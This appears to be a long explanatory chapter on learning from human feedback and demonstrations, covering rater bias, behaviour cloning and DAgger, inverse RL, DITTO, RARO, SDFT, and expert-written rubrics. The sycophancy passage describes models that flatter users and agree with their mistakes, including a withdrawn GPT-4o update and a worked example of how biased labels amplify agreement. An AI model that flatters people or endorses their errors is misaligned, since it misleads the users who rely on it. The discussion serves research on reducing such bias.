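A comparison also gives no information about behaviour that appears in neither attempt. If both tutoring replies announce the answer, the teacher can pick the kinder one but can't ask for a question instead. A rubric can describe the missing behaviour, although RL can't reward it until the policy tries it. Christiano and colleagues saw this problem when they gathered all their comparisons at the start of training. In the table-tennis game Pong, the learner sometimes avoided losing points without learning to score, and repeated the same endless rally. Collecting new comparisons during training reduces the problem because raters then see what the policy has started to do.

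### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Occasional mistakes by raters do little damage. Suppose careful raters choose the better reply 80% of the time. If one rater in ten picks at random instead, the better reply still wins 77% of the time. If that rater always picks the worse reply, the better reply wins 72% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out the raters who agreed least with the others did not improve their reward model.

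Adding raters also helps. When three people judged the same pair of summaries, the majority agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single rater. The researchers still collected only one judgement for most pairs, to cover more pairs. A majority vote can't remove a bias that the raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions can produce such biases, since people who label under the same conditions may err in the same direction and still agree with one another.

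Length is the most familiar example. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest length bias in human choices and concluded that length, sentiment and politeness each explain little on their own. Reward models can exaggerate such a bias. When people edited a summary to make it better and shorter, other people preferred the edit 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model in the summarisation study preferred it only 62.6% of the time.

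Length bias doesn't always favour long answers, however. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, and four of them were worse at picking the correct solution when it was wordy than when it was concise. Correcting for length raised one model's accuracy on wordy correct solutions from 56.2% to 75.5%, but cut another's from 83.7% to 46.6% without improving its accuracy on concise ones.

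Some questions need long answers, so controls for length can also remove a preference that raters were right to have. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which two such controls lowered the overall accuracy of reward models and more than doubled their failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer.

Raters' preference for agreement is more worrying, because it can conflict with the truth. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes a 2024 finding by Sharma and colleagues that people tended to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs. Researchers call the resulting behaviour in models sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering.

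*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines how a bias in the labels can grow during training. The formula behind DPO shows why even a small bias may have a large effect. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake in 30% of its replies, and raters choose the agreeing reply over a correction 62% of the time. That preference corresponds to a score gap of 0.5. If the replies are otherwise equal and β is 0.25, the policy with the highest penalised reward agrees with the mistake 76% of the time. If the raters had favoured corrections by the same margin, agreement would have fallen to about 5%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also notes that whether RLHF increases sycophancy depends on the bias in the comparisons. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes a constraint that stops the policy from becoming more sycophantic than the starting model.

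### Who does the rating

Companies now try to train some of these biases out of their raters. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes internal OpenAI documents and the work of hundreds of contractors who read real conversations with ChatGPT, summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and critique several replies. Under their guide, replies should be helpful, accurate and "appropriately warm", and the documents show contractors training the chatbot to be less sycophantic. Unlike raters who only mark which reply they prefer, these contractors have written standards and give reasons, but they must still decide how warm is appropriate.

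Another way to address rater error is to hire people who know the subject. Mercor, which recruits contractors for AI developers, told CBS News that its AI training jobs pay $105 an hour on average (*Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*). It pays generalists $50 an hour. High pay shows that developers want expertise, but it doesn't show how much the labels improve or whether experts' choices agree with rubric scores in fields such as law.

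Raters also need time to apply their expertise. A communications specialist told bianet for *Humans in the machine* that soon after she began rating work for a leading AI laboratory, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task. She also said that contractors went unpaid for tasks that overran, while the project's workforce tripled. One person's account can't show how common this is, but a deadline that hurries every rater could bias them all in the same way, perhaps towards answers that look right at a glance.

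Some raters don't try to pick the better answer. A contractor interviewed in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) admitted to choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst answer, and doubted that it made much difference among hundreds of other raters. If the others were careful, the contractor was probably right, because one rater among hundreds supplies only a small share of the ratings.

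Raters who use chatbots to do their work pose a different problem, because many of them may use similar chatbots that produce similar ratings. Contractors told Cox that companies often dismiss people for this, though nobody outside those companies knows how many go undetected. OpenAI's projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors, some of whom check the others' work for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of chatbots and unusual speed. Most of these clues are in the written critiques, so a rater who only had to pick the better answer would leave little evidence besides the time taken.

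## The case for demonstrations

A teacher replying to the pupil who said 99 makes many small decisions, such as how warmly to begin, which step to ask about and when to stop. She could explain some of them if asked, but her reply reflects all of them. Advocates of demonstrations therefore want developers to train AI systems on examples of the work itself.

Supporters of demonstrations also make practical arguments. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) points out that many tasks that lack automatic checks have plenty of expert answers, such as highly upvoted posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Demonstrating a task can also be easier than designing a reward for it. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives the example of a robot grasping an object.

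### Behaviour cloning and its loss

In behaviour cloning, the developer splits each demonstration into situations x and the actions a that the expert took in them, then trains a policy π to predict the actions. The simplest loss counts wrong predictions. In practice developers usually use the log loss, summed over every step of every demonstration:

loss = Σ log(1 / π(a | x)).

If the actions are words, this loss is the negative of the sum that supervised fine-tuning increases. The loss at a step is 0.11 if the policy gives the expert's action a probability of 0.9, but 4.61 if the probability is 0.01, so policies are penalized heavily for making the expert's action very unlikely.

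The weakness of this method is that the data contain only situations the expert got into. An experienced teacher rarely confuses a pupil for several messages in a row. If a model's first message confuses the pupil, the model must continue a conversation unlike any in its training data, which makes it more likely to go wrong again. Researchers call this compounding error.

### How fast mistakes can grow

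Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, compare two bounds on the damage. Suppose a learner picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations that the expert visits, the task lasts T steps, and each step costs at most 1. If J is the expected total cost and π* is the expert, then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

With an error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps, a learner can have as many as 100² × 0.01 = 100 extra failures, enough to fail at every step. The number of steps is squared because the learner can make a mistake at any step, and each mistake can cause failures at up to 100 steps.

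The bound describes the worst case. A learner that never recovers from its first slip would get about 37 of the 100 steps wrong on average. Ross and colleagues also cite an example in which a learner predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. If it always sees the correct previous item, it makes one mistake in 100. If it has to rely on its own previous prediction, the expected number of mistakes is

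T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)] / (4ε) + 1/2 = 28.7.

This is lower than 37 because a second slip can cancel the first.

The other bound applies to a learner whose error rate is ε in the situations that it gets into itself:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

Here u is the most points that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With the same figures, the learner loses at most u × 100 × 0.01 = u extra points over the whole task. If the expert can always recover with a loss of 3 points, the learner's extra loss is therefore at most 3. Doubling the length of the task doubles this bound but quadruples the earlier one. If some mistakes are irreparable, however, u can be as large as T, and this bound is then no better than the earlier one.

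### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

To get a low error rate in the learner's own situations, the developer needs to know what the expert would do in them. Ross and colleagues collect this information with a method called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The developer trains a policy on the expert's demonstrations and lets it attempt the task. The expert then gives the right action for each situation the policy reached, and the developer adds these answers to the data and retrains the policy on all of it. For the tutor, a teacher would read conversations the model had already muddled and write the next message in each.

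Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a badly steered kart falls off a track floating in space. A human expert demonstrated the steering. With plain behaviour cloning, extra laps from the expert didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were much alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart never fell off after 15 rounds of about one lap each.

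In a Super Mario game, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert had always jumped from some distance away, so its demonstrations never showed what to do right next to an obstacle. The policy trained with DAgger eventually learned to get free. DAgger helped less in handwriting recognition, where an earlier mistake affects only a small part of the next input. It raised accuracy per character from 83.6% to 85.5%.

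The disadvantage of DAgger is that the expert has to stay available throughout training. A developer who has a million old answers from Stack Exchange can't ask their authors what they would have written after a model's bad opening sentence.

### What changed in the theory

For years researchers took the square law to mean that cloning needs far more demonstrations as tasks get longer. Foster and colleagues showed that this doesn't follow if the developer uses the log loss. Let H be the number of steps, R the highest possible total reward, n the number of demonstrations, |Π| the number of policies that the learner could end up with, and δ the chance that the guarantee fails. The older analysis put the gap between expert and learner at roughly

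R · H · log(|Π| / δ) / n.

For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, the new bound is

8R · log(2|Π| / δ) / n.

In a 100-step task worth up to one point per step, the factor in front of the logarithm falls from about 10,000 to 800. If the only reward is a single point for finishing, the new bound doesn't depend on the length of the task.

The proof works with whole attempts rather than single steps. Until the learner and the expert first disagree, they are in the same situations, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them is in control. An attempt without disagreement adds nothing to the gap, so the gap is at most R times that chance. The formula T²ε still holds for a given error rate ε, but Foster and colleagues improved the estimate of how quickly disagreement becomes rare as demonstrations are added.

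For this result to hold, one of the available policies must match the expert exactly, and the learner should use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. Under these conditions, no method that consults the expert during training can do better in general. DAgger can still help a learner with separate parameters for each step.

Ross and colleagues' games probably violate the first condition. The kart learner steered with a simple linear formula applied to a shrunken image, and the Mario expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, which the learner couldn't see. Foster and colleagues accept that DAgger may have practical benefits that their assumptions miss. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, cloning did no worse on longer tasks. The results for text were similar but less clear.

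Experts who vary their actions are harder to learn from. In the worst case, the number of demonstrations needed grows with the square of the task's length, and consulting the expert doesn't help in general here either. Tutoring is closer to learning from such experts, because a good teacher can begin the same explanation in many ways.

### Inferring what the expert wanted

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from demonstrations. The developer looks for a reward under which the expert's behaviour would be the best choice, or nearly the best, and then trains a policy on it with ordinary RL. This lets the learner practise in situations the expert never demonstrated.

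The trouble is that many rewards fit the same behaviour. Suppose a teacher could respond to a mistake in three ways but always asks a question. The table gives four rewards that would explain this choice.

| Reply | Only questions count | The same, times ten | Nothing matters | Hints are nearly as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks a question | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Gives a hint | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
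| Announces the answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Asking is a best choice in all four columns. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists the sources of ambiguity that the columns illustrate: a constant reward makes any behaviour optimal, rescaling a reward doesn't change which behaviour is optimal, and two different rewards may make the same action optimal in every situation observed.

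This ambiguity is often harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a developer who wants a good policy needs only a reward with the same best policies as the true reward. But the choice of reward matters if the tutor now has to write comments on a printed worksheet, where the pupil can't reply to a question. The last reward in the table favours a hint, while the first gives no reason to prefer a hint to the answer.

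Maximum-entropy IRL narrows the choice by assuming that experts usually choose well but sometimes don't, and that worse choices are rarer. In a single decision, the chance of each reply is

P(reply) = exp(r(reply)) / Σ exp(r),

where the sum covers all the available replies. Suppose that in 100 similar conversations the teacher asks a question 80 times, gives a hint 15 times and announces the answer 5 times. Then a question is worth log(80/5) = 2.77 more than announcing the answer, and a hint is worth log(15/5) = 1.10 more. A constant reward no longer fits, because it would predict each reply a third of the time.

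These figures depend on the assumption that the teacher's choices reflect what she values. If she announced the answer five times because she was tired, the method still treats those choices as evidence of her values. Inverse reinforcement learning in general relies on near-optimal demonstrations, which Bıyık says people rarely give robots.

Adversarial methods train a classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's, rather than trying to find a single true reward. They reward the learner for behaviour that the classifier labels as the expert's. As the learner improves, the classifier has to detect subtler differences. The reward at any point in training depends on the differences that remain, which is enough for imitation but may reveal little about the expert's goal.

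More data can also help show what a demonstrator values. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes work that combines different kinds of feedback, or behaviour from several tasks. For example, watching the teacher mark a few worksheets would show whether she values hints.

### Making comparisons out of demonstrations

*Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam et al., 2024) introduced DITTO, a method for adapting a language model to one person's writing from fewer than ten examples. The developer first does a little supervised fine-tuning on the examples. The model then writes its own answers to the same prompts, and the developer assumes that the person's answer is better than any of them. The developer can produce as many of these comparisons as they want and use them to train the model with direct preference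 optimization (DPO). About a tenth of the training pairs instead compare answers from a later and an earlier version of the model, on the assumption that training has improved it.

In one study, 16 people edited emails by GPT-4 until they were satisfied. DITTO's win rate was 12 percentage points higher than supervised fine-tuning's. It was 27.9 points higher than that of prompts the participants had written to describe what they wanted. Advocates of demonstrations would expect that result, although emails by 16 people are a small test. Shaikh and colleagues also report that DITTO needed about a tenth as much data from each person as asking for comparisons did.

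The assumption that the expert's answer is always better than the model's suits personal style, since a person's own writing is the best example of their style. It is riskier for mathematics, where the model's answer may be just as correct as the expert's. Cai and colleagues tried a related method, three rounds of DPO on pairs that always favoured the expert's answer. Their 7-billion-parameter model solved 44.2% of a set of mathematics problems before this training and 36.9% after it.

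### Learning to pass for the expert

Cai and colleagues' method, RARO, is a form of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) designed to teach a model reasoning from demonstrations that contain only final answers. Supervised fine-tuning can't do this directly because many chains of reasoning could lead to the same answer, and the answer's probability is a sum over all of them, with far too many terms to compute.

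In RARO, one language model plays two roles. As the policy, it reasons about a question and writes an answer. As the critic, it sees that answer and the expert's, unlabeled, and reasons about which one the expert wrote. The critic gets a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer, and the policy gets 1 when the critic picks the policy's. The critic may also declare a tie, which gives both roles a partial reward. If the critic's reward for a tie is 0.55, one of the values tested, its best strategy is to declare a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure which answer is the expert's. Without this option, a critic facing equally good answers would have to guess, and its guesses would give the policy random rewards.

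The table shows the results for three tasks. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24, and DeepMath is a collection of harder mathematics problems. For poetry, the score is how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the expert's. The last column shows results for RL with an automatic checker, which RARO does not use.

| Task and model size | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | RARO | RL with a checker |
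|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry wins, 7 billion | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | none |

On Countdown, the model trained with RARO learned to propose combinations, reject totals that were too high and try again. The fine-tuned model did none of this. RARO also benefited more from extra reasoning, reaching 61.3% when its reasoning limit was doubled. On DeepMath, however, it remained well behind RL with a checker.

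The critic is also useful after training. When it judged a knockout tournament among 16 answers to each DeepMath question, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 53.6%. But the method is sensitive to changes in its design. Removing the critic's reasoning, its store of past answers or its access to the expert's answer lowered the same model's accuracy by four to six points.

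A critic may also learn to recognise the expert's style instead of the quality of the work. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counters this by changing the critic's training examples. The model's own reasoning counts as a good example if it reaches the same answer as the expert's, and the bad examples include expert reasoning with errors added. Expert style is therefore no longer a reliable clue. The labels are still rough, because faulty reasoning sometimes leads to the right answer.

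### Learning from a copy that has seen the answer

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler source of guidance, the model itself. A language model can often follow an example in its prompt without any training, so self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), the paper's method, uses two copies of the same model. The teacher copy sees the question and an expert's answer, with an instruction to respond in its own way. The student copy sees only the question and writes a response. At every token, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's for the same partial response.

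This resembles DAgger, with the teacher copy standing in for the expert. The guidance covers the responses that the student actually writes, including its mistakes, and nobody has to stay on call. Shenfeld and colleagues also interpret it as a kind of IRL, in which the implied reward for a response y to question x, given a demonstration c, is

r = log π(y | x, c) − log π(y | x).

Suppose the student has a 30% chance of announcing 56 to the pupil who said 99, and the teacher copy, which has seen an expert ask a question instead, has a 3% chance. The implied reward for announcing it is log(0.03/0.30) = −2.3. Treating this log ratio as a reward fits a version of the loss that Shenfeld and colleagues derived but mostly didn't use, because a related version worked better in practice.

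The method depends on the teacher copy understanding the demonstration. A 7-billion-parameter model chose the right software tool for a request 42% of the time alone and 100% of the time with a demonstration. The demonstration answered the same request, so the model may have simply copied it, but the researchers read 50 of the model's explanations and found valid reasoning in all of them.

In another experiment, a model learned about natural disasters that happened after its original training. It answered 89% of questions fully correctly after SDFT and 80% after supervised fine-tuning. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, the scores were 98% and 80%. A model trained on three skills one after another kept the earlier ones with SDFT but lost much of them with supervised fine-tuning.

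The two methods differed most on a model that already reasoned at length. Shenfeld and colleagues trained it on medical answers without reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its responses by almost a third, apparently because the model copied the brevity of the examples. SDFT raised accuracy to 43.7% and kept most of the responses' length.

SDFT takes about four times as long as supervised fine-tuning, and it performed worse on a model with 3 billion parameters, which was poor at learning from examples in its prompt. On science questions, SDFT beat supervised fine-tuning by four points at 7 billion parameters and by seven at 14 billion. The student can also pick up the teacher's verbal habits, such as opening with "Based on the text..." when there is no text. *iSDFT* (2026) attributes a related risk to SDFT's design, which treats the teacher's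 probabilities as the exact target for each token rather than as a hint about which way to adjust the student's.

### Whether the demonstrator sets the limit

Critics object that a learner trained to imitate a person can't surpass that person, and this is largely true of behaviour cloning. Foster and colleagues measure success by how close the learner comes to the expert, however good or bad the expert is.

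A learner can do better if the demonstrations also show what the expert rejected. *An Extensible Interactive Interface for Agent Design* (Rahtz, Fang and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which a person landed a simulated spacecraft by repeatedly choosing among short previews of what it might do next. About 80% of the person's landings succeeded. A policy trained on eight demonstrations, using comparisons between the chosen and rejected previews, succeeded more than 90% of the time. In earlier tests, cloning the choices alone had often done much worse than the demonstrations. The eight demonstrations took 15 minutes, but creating the manoeuvres to choose from had already taken the person about an hour.

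The evidence from language models is weaker. Shaikh and colleagues prove that DITTO will outperform the demonstrator if there is enough room for improvement and the trained policy is close enough to the best one. But their method assumes that the demonstrator already maximises the reward, which would leave no room for improvement, so the proof matters only for imperfect demonstrators.

RARO's poems beat the expert's only one time in four. Its reward may discourage surpassing the expert, since a recognisably better poem is also easy to tell apart from the expert's. But RARO did learn a way of working that the demonstrations didn't contain, such as trial and error on Countdown.

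SDFT has a similar limit, because the teacher copy has only the model's existing knowledge and what the demonstration adds. Still, the student kept its lead over the original model even when each had 128 attempts at a problem. It had therefore probably learned to solve some new problems, as well as becoming more reliable on those it could already solve. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest following SDFT with RL where a reward is available.

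## Whether experts can state the standards they apply

A developer who pays experts to write rubrics assumes that the experts can say what they look for in good work. Psychologists have long doubted that people can do this reliably. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to pick the pair on the far right. None gave its position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that position had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a choice with a plausible reason, without direct knowledge of what caused it.

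An expert who explains a mark may repeat what the textbooks recommend. That explanation would poorly describe how the expert decides, but it might still make a good rubric, since a rubric only has to separate better work from worse. Experts' insight into their own judgment therefore matters less than how well their criteria make that distinction.

### What interviews bring out

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for getting experts to describe their work. Researchers use it to find the decisions an observer can't see and the knowledge behind them, as *Development and application of a multi-modal task analysis to support intelligent tutoring* explains. To measure how much experts leave out of their descriptions, researchers need an independent record of the steps, which they seldom have. The systematic review *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research*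 counts 73 studies that used interviews and 27 that used observation, but only two that compared interviews with a gold standard for the procedure.

Interviewing several experts helps, because one may remember what another forgets. *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery* found that in all seven articles that described their interviews, the researchers interviewed more than one expert and then worked towards a version everyone accepted. In five studies without a control group, trainees knew more about the procedure after training based on such interviews, so surgeons can evidently state much that is worth learning. But a step that every surgeon performs without thinking could be missing from all the interviews, and their agreement wouldn't reveal the omission.

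University lecturers routinely have to write down their standards. McGrath and Donaghue (2025), in *Tacit Knowledge and a Mysterious Code*, asked 118 course leaders at a British university for their marking rubrics and received 50. Only 19 had a separate criterion for academic writing. One of these rubrics distinguished work "with some engaging elements" from work in "a highly engaging style". An experienced lecturer may know the difference, but a student or an LLM judge would have to guess.

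McGrath and Donaghue attribute such vagueness to how lecturers learned to write, mostly by taking part in their discipline without being taught the rules. They also cite research in which some markers ignored the rubric or graded by intuition. Their own sample is small, and a rubric may lack a writing criterion because the assignment tests something else. Still, these rubrics were in use, and the people who wrote them had good reason to make them clear.

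### What the tutors didn't tell the interviewers

Cho and colleagues, at the University of Minnesota, tested whether expert tutors' replies contain useful knowledge that the tutors leave out when they describe their work. To represent the tutors' own account, the researchers used a framework of three decisions that Wang and colleagues developed from interviews with four expert maths tutors. Each decision has a list of options, such as "provide a hint" or "encourage the student".

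For the alternative, they gave GPT-4o 320 tutoring conversations. Each ended in a pupil's mistake, followed by a novice's reply and an expert's. They told the model to extract the experts' thinking process, and it produced eight steps:

1. Identify the mistake.
2. Acknowledge the pupil's effort.
3. Clarify the concept.
4. Ask probing questions.
5. Give an example of the correct method.
6. Encourage another attempt.
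7. Check that the pupil has understood.
8. End with encouragement.

GPT-4o also wrote one set of steps without seeing any conversations, and another from the conversations but limited to three steps to match the experts' framework.

In the first study, GPT-4o followed each kind of guidance to respond to the mistakes in 122 new conversations. In the second, 456 people who had never tutored maths read one kind of guidance, or none, and each responded to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored every reply out of 10 for usefulness and caring, and in the first study also for sounding human. The table gives the average scores.

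| Guidance | GPT-4o's replies: points gained over no guidance | Novices' replies: points behind the expert's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.84 |
| Framework from interviews with experts | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Steps from GPT-4o without conversations | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Steps from expert conversations | 0.72 | −0.09 |
| The same, limited to three steps | 0.62 | 0.46 |

The steps from expert conversations scored 0.25 points higher than the experts' own framework in the first study and 0.52 points higher in the second, and both differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Cho and colleagues conclude that the tutors knew more than they could explain, and that a model could put some of that knowledge into words by analyzing what they did.

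The model mostly added warmth. In the second study, the eight steps improved novices' scores for caring by 0.82 points more than the experts' framework did, but the difference in usefulness was small enough to be due to chance. The framework listed encouragement as one of many options, while the eight steps put it first. About 60% of the novices who used the eight steps opened their replies with a phrase such as "Good try", compared with about 40% of those who used the steps that GPT-4o had written without conversations. This looks like what Collins calls relational knowledge, because the expert tutors could probably have said "praise the attempt first" if an interviewer had asked how to begin.

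Cho and colleagues also gave GPT-4o general tips from two teaching websites on how to correct students. These tips contained the same warmth, and the replies scored about as well overall as with the eight steps. The eight steps did better on usefulness, by 0.40 and 0.60 points, so the expert conversations seem to have supplied some knowledge specific to teaching maths. Guidance drawn from only one to three conversations produced replies that scored near or below the experts' own. Larger samples gave steadier and better results until the improvement levelled off.

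Results with other models make it less clear that expert behaviour caused the improvement. Cho and colleagues repeated the whole first study with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The steps from conversations again beat the experts' framework, but they weren't clearly better than steps the models wrote without seeing any conversations. These models may already have learned enough about tutoring in training. With Claude 3 Haiku, an older and much weaker model, the experts' framework beat everything the model wrote.

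The scores also need cautious interpretation because GPT-4o both wrote the guidance and marked the replies in the main studies. Eight people with tutoring experience rated a sample of 40 replies. Their ranking had a correlation with GPT-4o's of 0.71 overall and 0.79 for caring, but only 0.54 for usefulness, which measured whether a reply would help the pupil learn. Because the tutors used the same written definitions as GPT-4o, their agreement suggests that the model applied the criteria roughly as people would, but it can't show that the criteria cover everything that makes a good tutor.

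In the first study, the experts' own replies scored only 0.04 points higher than replies GPT-4o wrote without guidance. Experts may be hardly better than the model at responding to a single mistake, or the three criteria may miss part of their skill. Cho and colleagues didn't measure how much pupils learned from the replies, which might have shown which explanation is right.

### Lawyers with and without a rubric

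*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested expert-written rubrics against pairwise comparisons in commercial law. The 30 tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief, came from a collection owned by Harvey, a legal AI company. Legal experts had written a rubric for each task, and other legal experts had reviewed it. The researchers recruited 51 lawyers. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers with the rubric or compared the same kind of answers in pairs without it.

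No agreed ranking of the answers existed, so Yang and colleagues made one by telling Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers that were "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in six respects, including precision, completeness and nuance. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience considered the differences realistic. They tested whether each method would put the three levels in the intended order.

The researchers measured this with Spearman's rank correlation,

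ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's positions in the two rankings. For three items this is 1 − Σd²/4. The correct order scores 1, an order with two neighbours swapped scores 0.5, a complete reversal scores −1, and random orders average 0. Over the 30 tasks, comparisons averaged 0.908 and rubrics 0.150. Comparisons were also faster, with a median of 1.9 minutes each against 4.7 for a rubric score.

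These figures combine the judgements of many lawyers, which makes the gap look larger than it is for one lawyer. In single comparisons, lawyers chose the answer from the higher level 66.9% of the time. Rubric scores put a pair in the right order 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Lawyers compared each pair of levels on a task 17 times on average. If 17 lawyers are each right 66.9% of the time and judge independently, their majority is right about 93% of the time. Averaging rubric scores also removes random errors by the markers, but it can't correct for anything the rubric fails to measure.

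The rubrics rarely distinguished between the levels. When the researchers compared answers from two levels on a single criterion, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. In a sample of five rubrics, most criteria concerned completeness. An intermediate answer from a capable model presumably also covers most of the required points, and differs from an excellent one in how well it handles them.

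Length explains much of the lawyers' success, however. The answer from the higher level was the longer one in 99.3% of the original comparisons. Yang and colleagues therefore asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again, after replacing the weaker answer with a new one that was longer than the excellent answer. The lawyers' preference for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If Q is the advantage from quality and L the advantage from length, in percentage points, then

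50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7,

which gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. About two thirds of the original advantage therefore goes with length. For answers of equal length, this simple model predicts that lawyers would choose the excellent one about 57% of the time, not far above the rubrics' 54.2%. It may overstate the bias, because a longer legal answer can contain more useful analysis, and the new answers may have been better as well as longer.

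The most experienced lawyers did worst, though they should have done best if the lawyers were drawing on tacit knowledge. Lawyers with up to seven years' experience chose the answer from the higher level about 74% of the time, compared with 56% for those with 20 years or more. The senior group had only seven lawyers, so the difference may be due to chance. Or the senior lawyers may have disagreed with Claude about what makes an answer excellent, in which case the ranking is a doubtful standard.

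### The right criteria with the wrong weights

Experts can name sensible criteria and still misjudge their relative importance. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, examined 60 expert-written rubrics, half for professional tasks and half for technical tasks on a computer's command line. A panel of five voted on whether each criterion was essential, and the researchers turned the votes into a content validity ratio:

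CVR = (nₑ − N/2) / (N/2).

Here N is the size of the panel and nₑ is the number who called the criterion essential. Four votes out of five give 0.6, and one vote gives −0.6. Criteria with higher ratios should carry more weight. The researchers could test this in 48 rubrics, because the panel's ratings gave no ranking in the other 12. In 10 of the 48, criteria with higher ratios tended to carry less weight. A tutoring rubric would have this fault if it gave five points for a friendly greeting and two for letting pupils find the answer themselves, when the panel had rated the second more essential.

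But GPT-5.5 played all five experts on the panel, for example a cardiologist and a paramedic for a task about emergency heart care. The result shows that 10 rubrics differed from GPT-5.5's judgments about what matters, and the human experts may sometimes have been right. More favorably for the experts, the same analysis found that an average of 83.5% of a rubric's weight went to criteria the panel considered essential. Within a rubric, however, the weights followed the panel's ranking only loosely, with an average correlation of 0.195.

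For each rubric, Aich and colleagues also calculated the largest share of the score an answer could keep after failing one essential criterion and meeting all the others. The average was 95%. Long lists make this almost unavoidable, since each of 20 equally weighted criteria is worth only 5%. A gate like the one Yu and colleagues used would prevent it, so the fault lies more in the scoring rule than in what the expert can state.

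### How far revision can repair a rubric

Advocates of rubrics can reply that all this evidence concerns first attempts, and that experts improve their criteria once they see them in use. People do seem to work out their standards partly by applying them, which *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) calls criteria drift. They need criteria to grade a model's outputs, but grading helps them decide what the criteria should be. The Surge AI expert, too, rewrote the alliteration criterion only after seeing it applied.

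This helps the case for rubrics, because a poor first draft may be weak evidence of what an expert can eventually put into words. It also makes a rubric harder to finish, because during training a policy starts to produce kinds of answers the expert has never read, and some may bring out standards the expert hadn't thought to write down.

The legal rubrics offer a small test of whether revision helps. Yang and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 mark answers with them, and it scored excellent answers above intermediate ones on only 37% of tasks. The problem was the deductions for errors such as invented facts and irrelevant material. Excellent answers earned more points than intermediate ones but also lost more. When the researchers dropped the deductions, GPT-5.4 ranked the two levels correctly on 83% of tasks, compared with 70% when it compared answers directly.

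The same change helped human markers only a little, and their share rose from 57% to 63%. It therefore fixed a problem with how GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics but left most of the lawyers' difficulty unresolved. It may also have helped for the wrong reason, since without penalties a longer answer has more chances to earn points and no risk of losing them.

Aich and colleagues list nine kinds of fault in rubrics, including vague wording, missing criteria, duplicates and several requirements packed into one criterion. They deliberately introduced eight of these into the 60 rubrics. A simple statistical model then identified the fault 75.0% of the time from changes in 17 measurements of each rubric's quality. Claude Opus 4.8, which read only the task and the rubric, was right 56.7% of the time. It recognised 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound, so it would raise many false alarms if a developer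 used it to review an expert's work. The statistical model is more accurate, but it has to compare each rubric with a sound original, and a developer checking a first draft doesn't have one.

Bad weights, the ninth fault, are even harder to spot by reading, because every criterion can be clear and relevant. When Aich and colleagues moved weight from essential criteria to inessential ones, 16 of their 17 measurements didn't change. To detect the shift, they needed separate statistics that compared the weights with the panel's votes. The simplest fix may be to remove the weights. Gunjal and colleagues got slightly better results without them when the judge gave one overall score.

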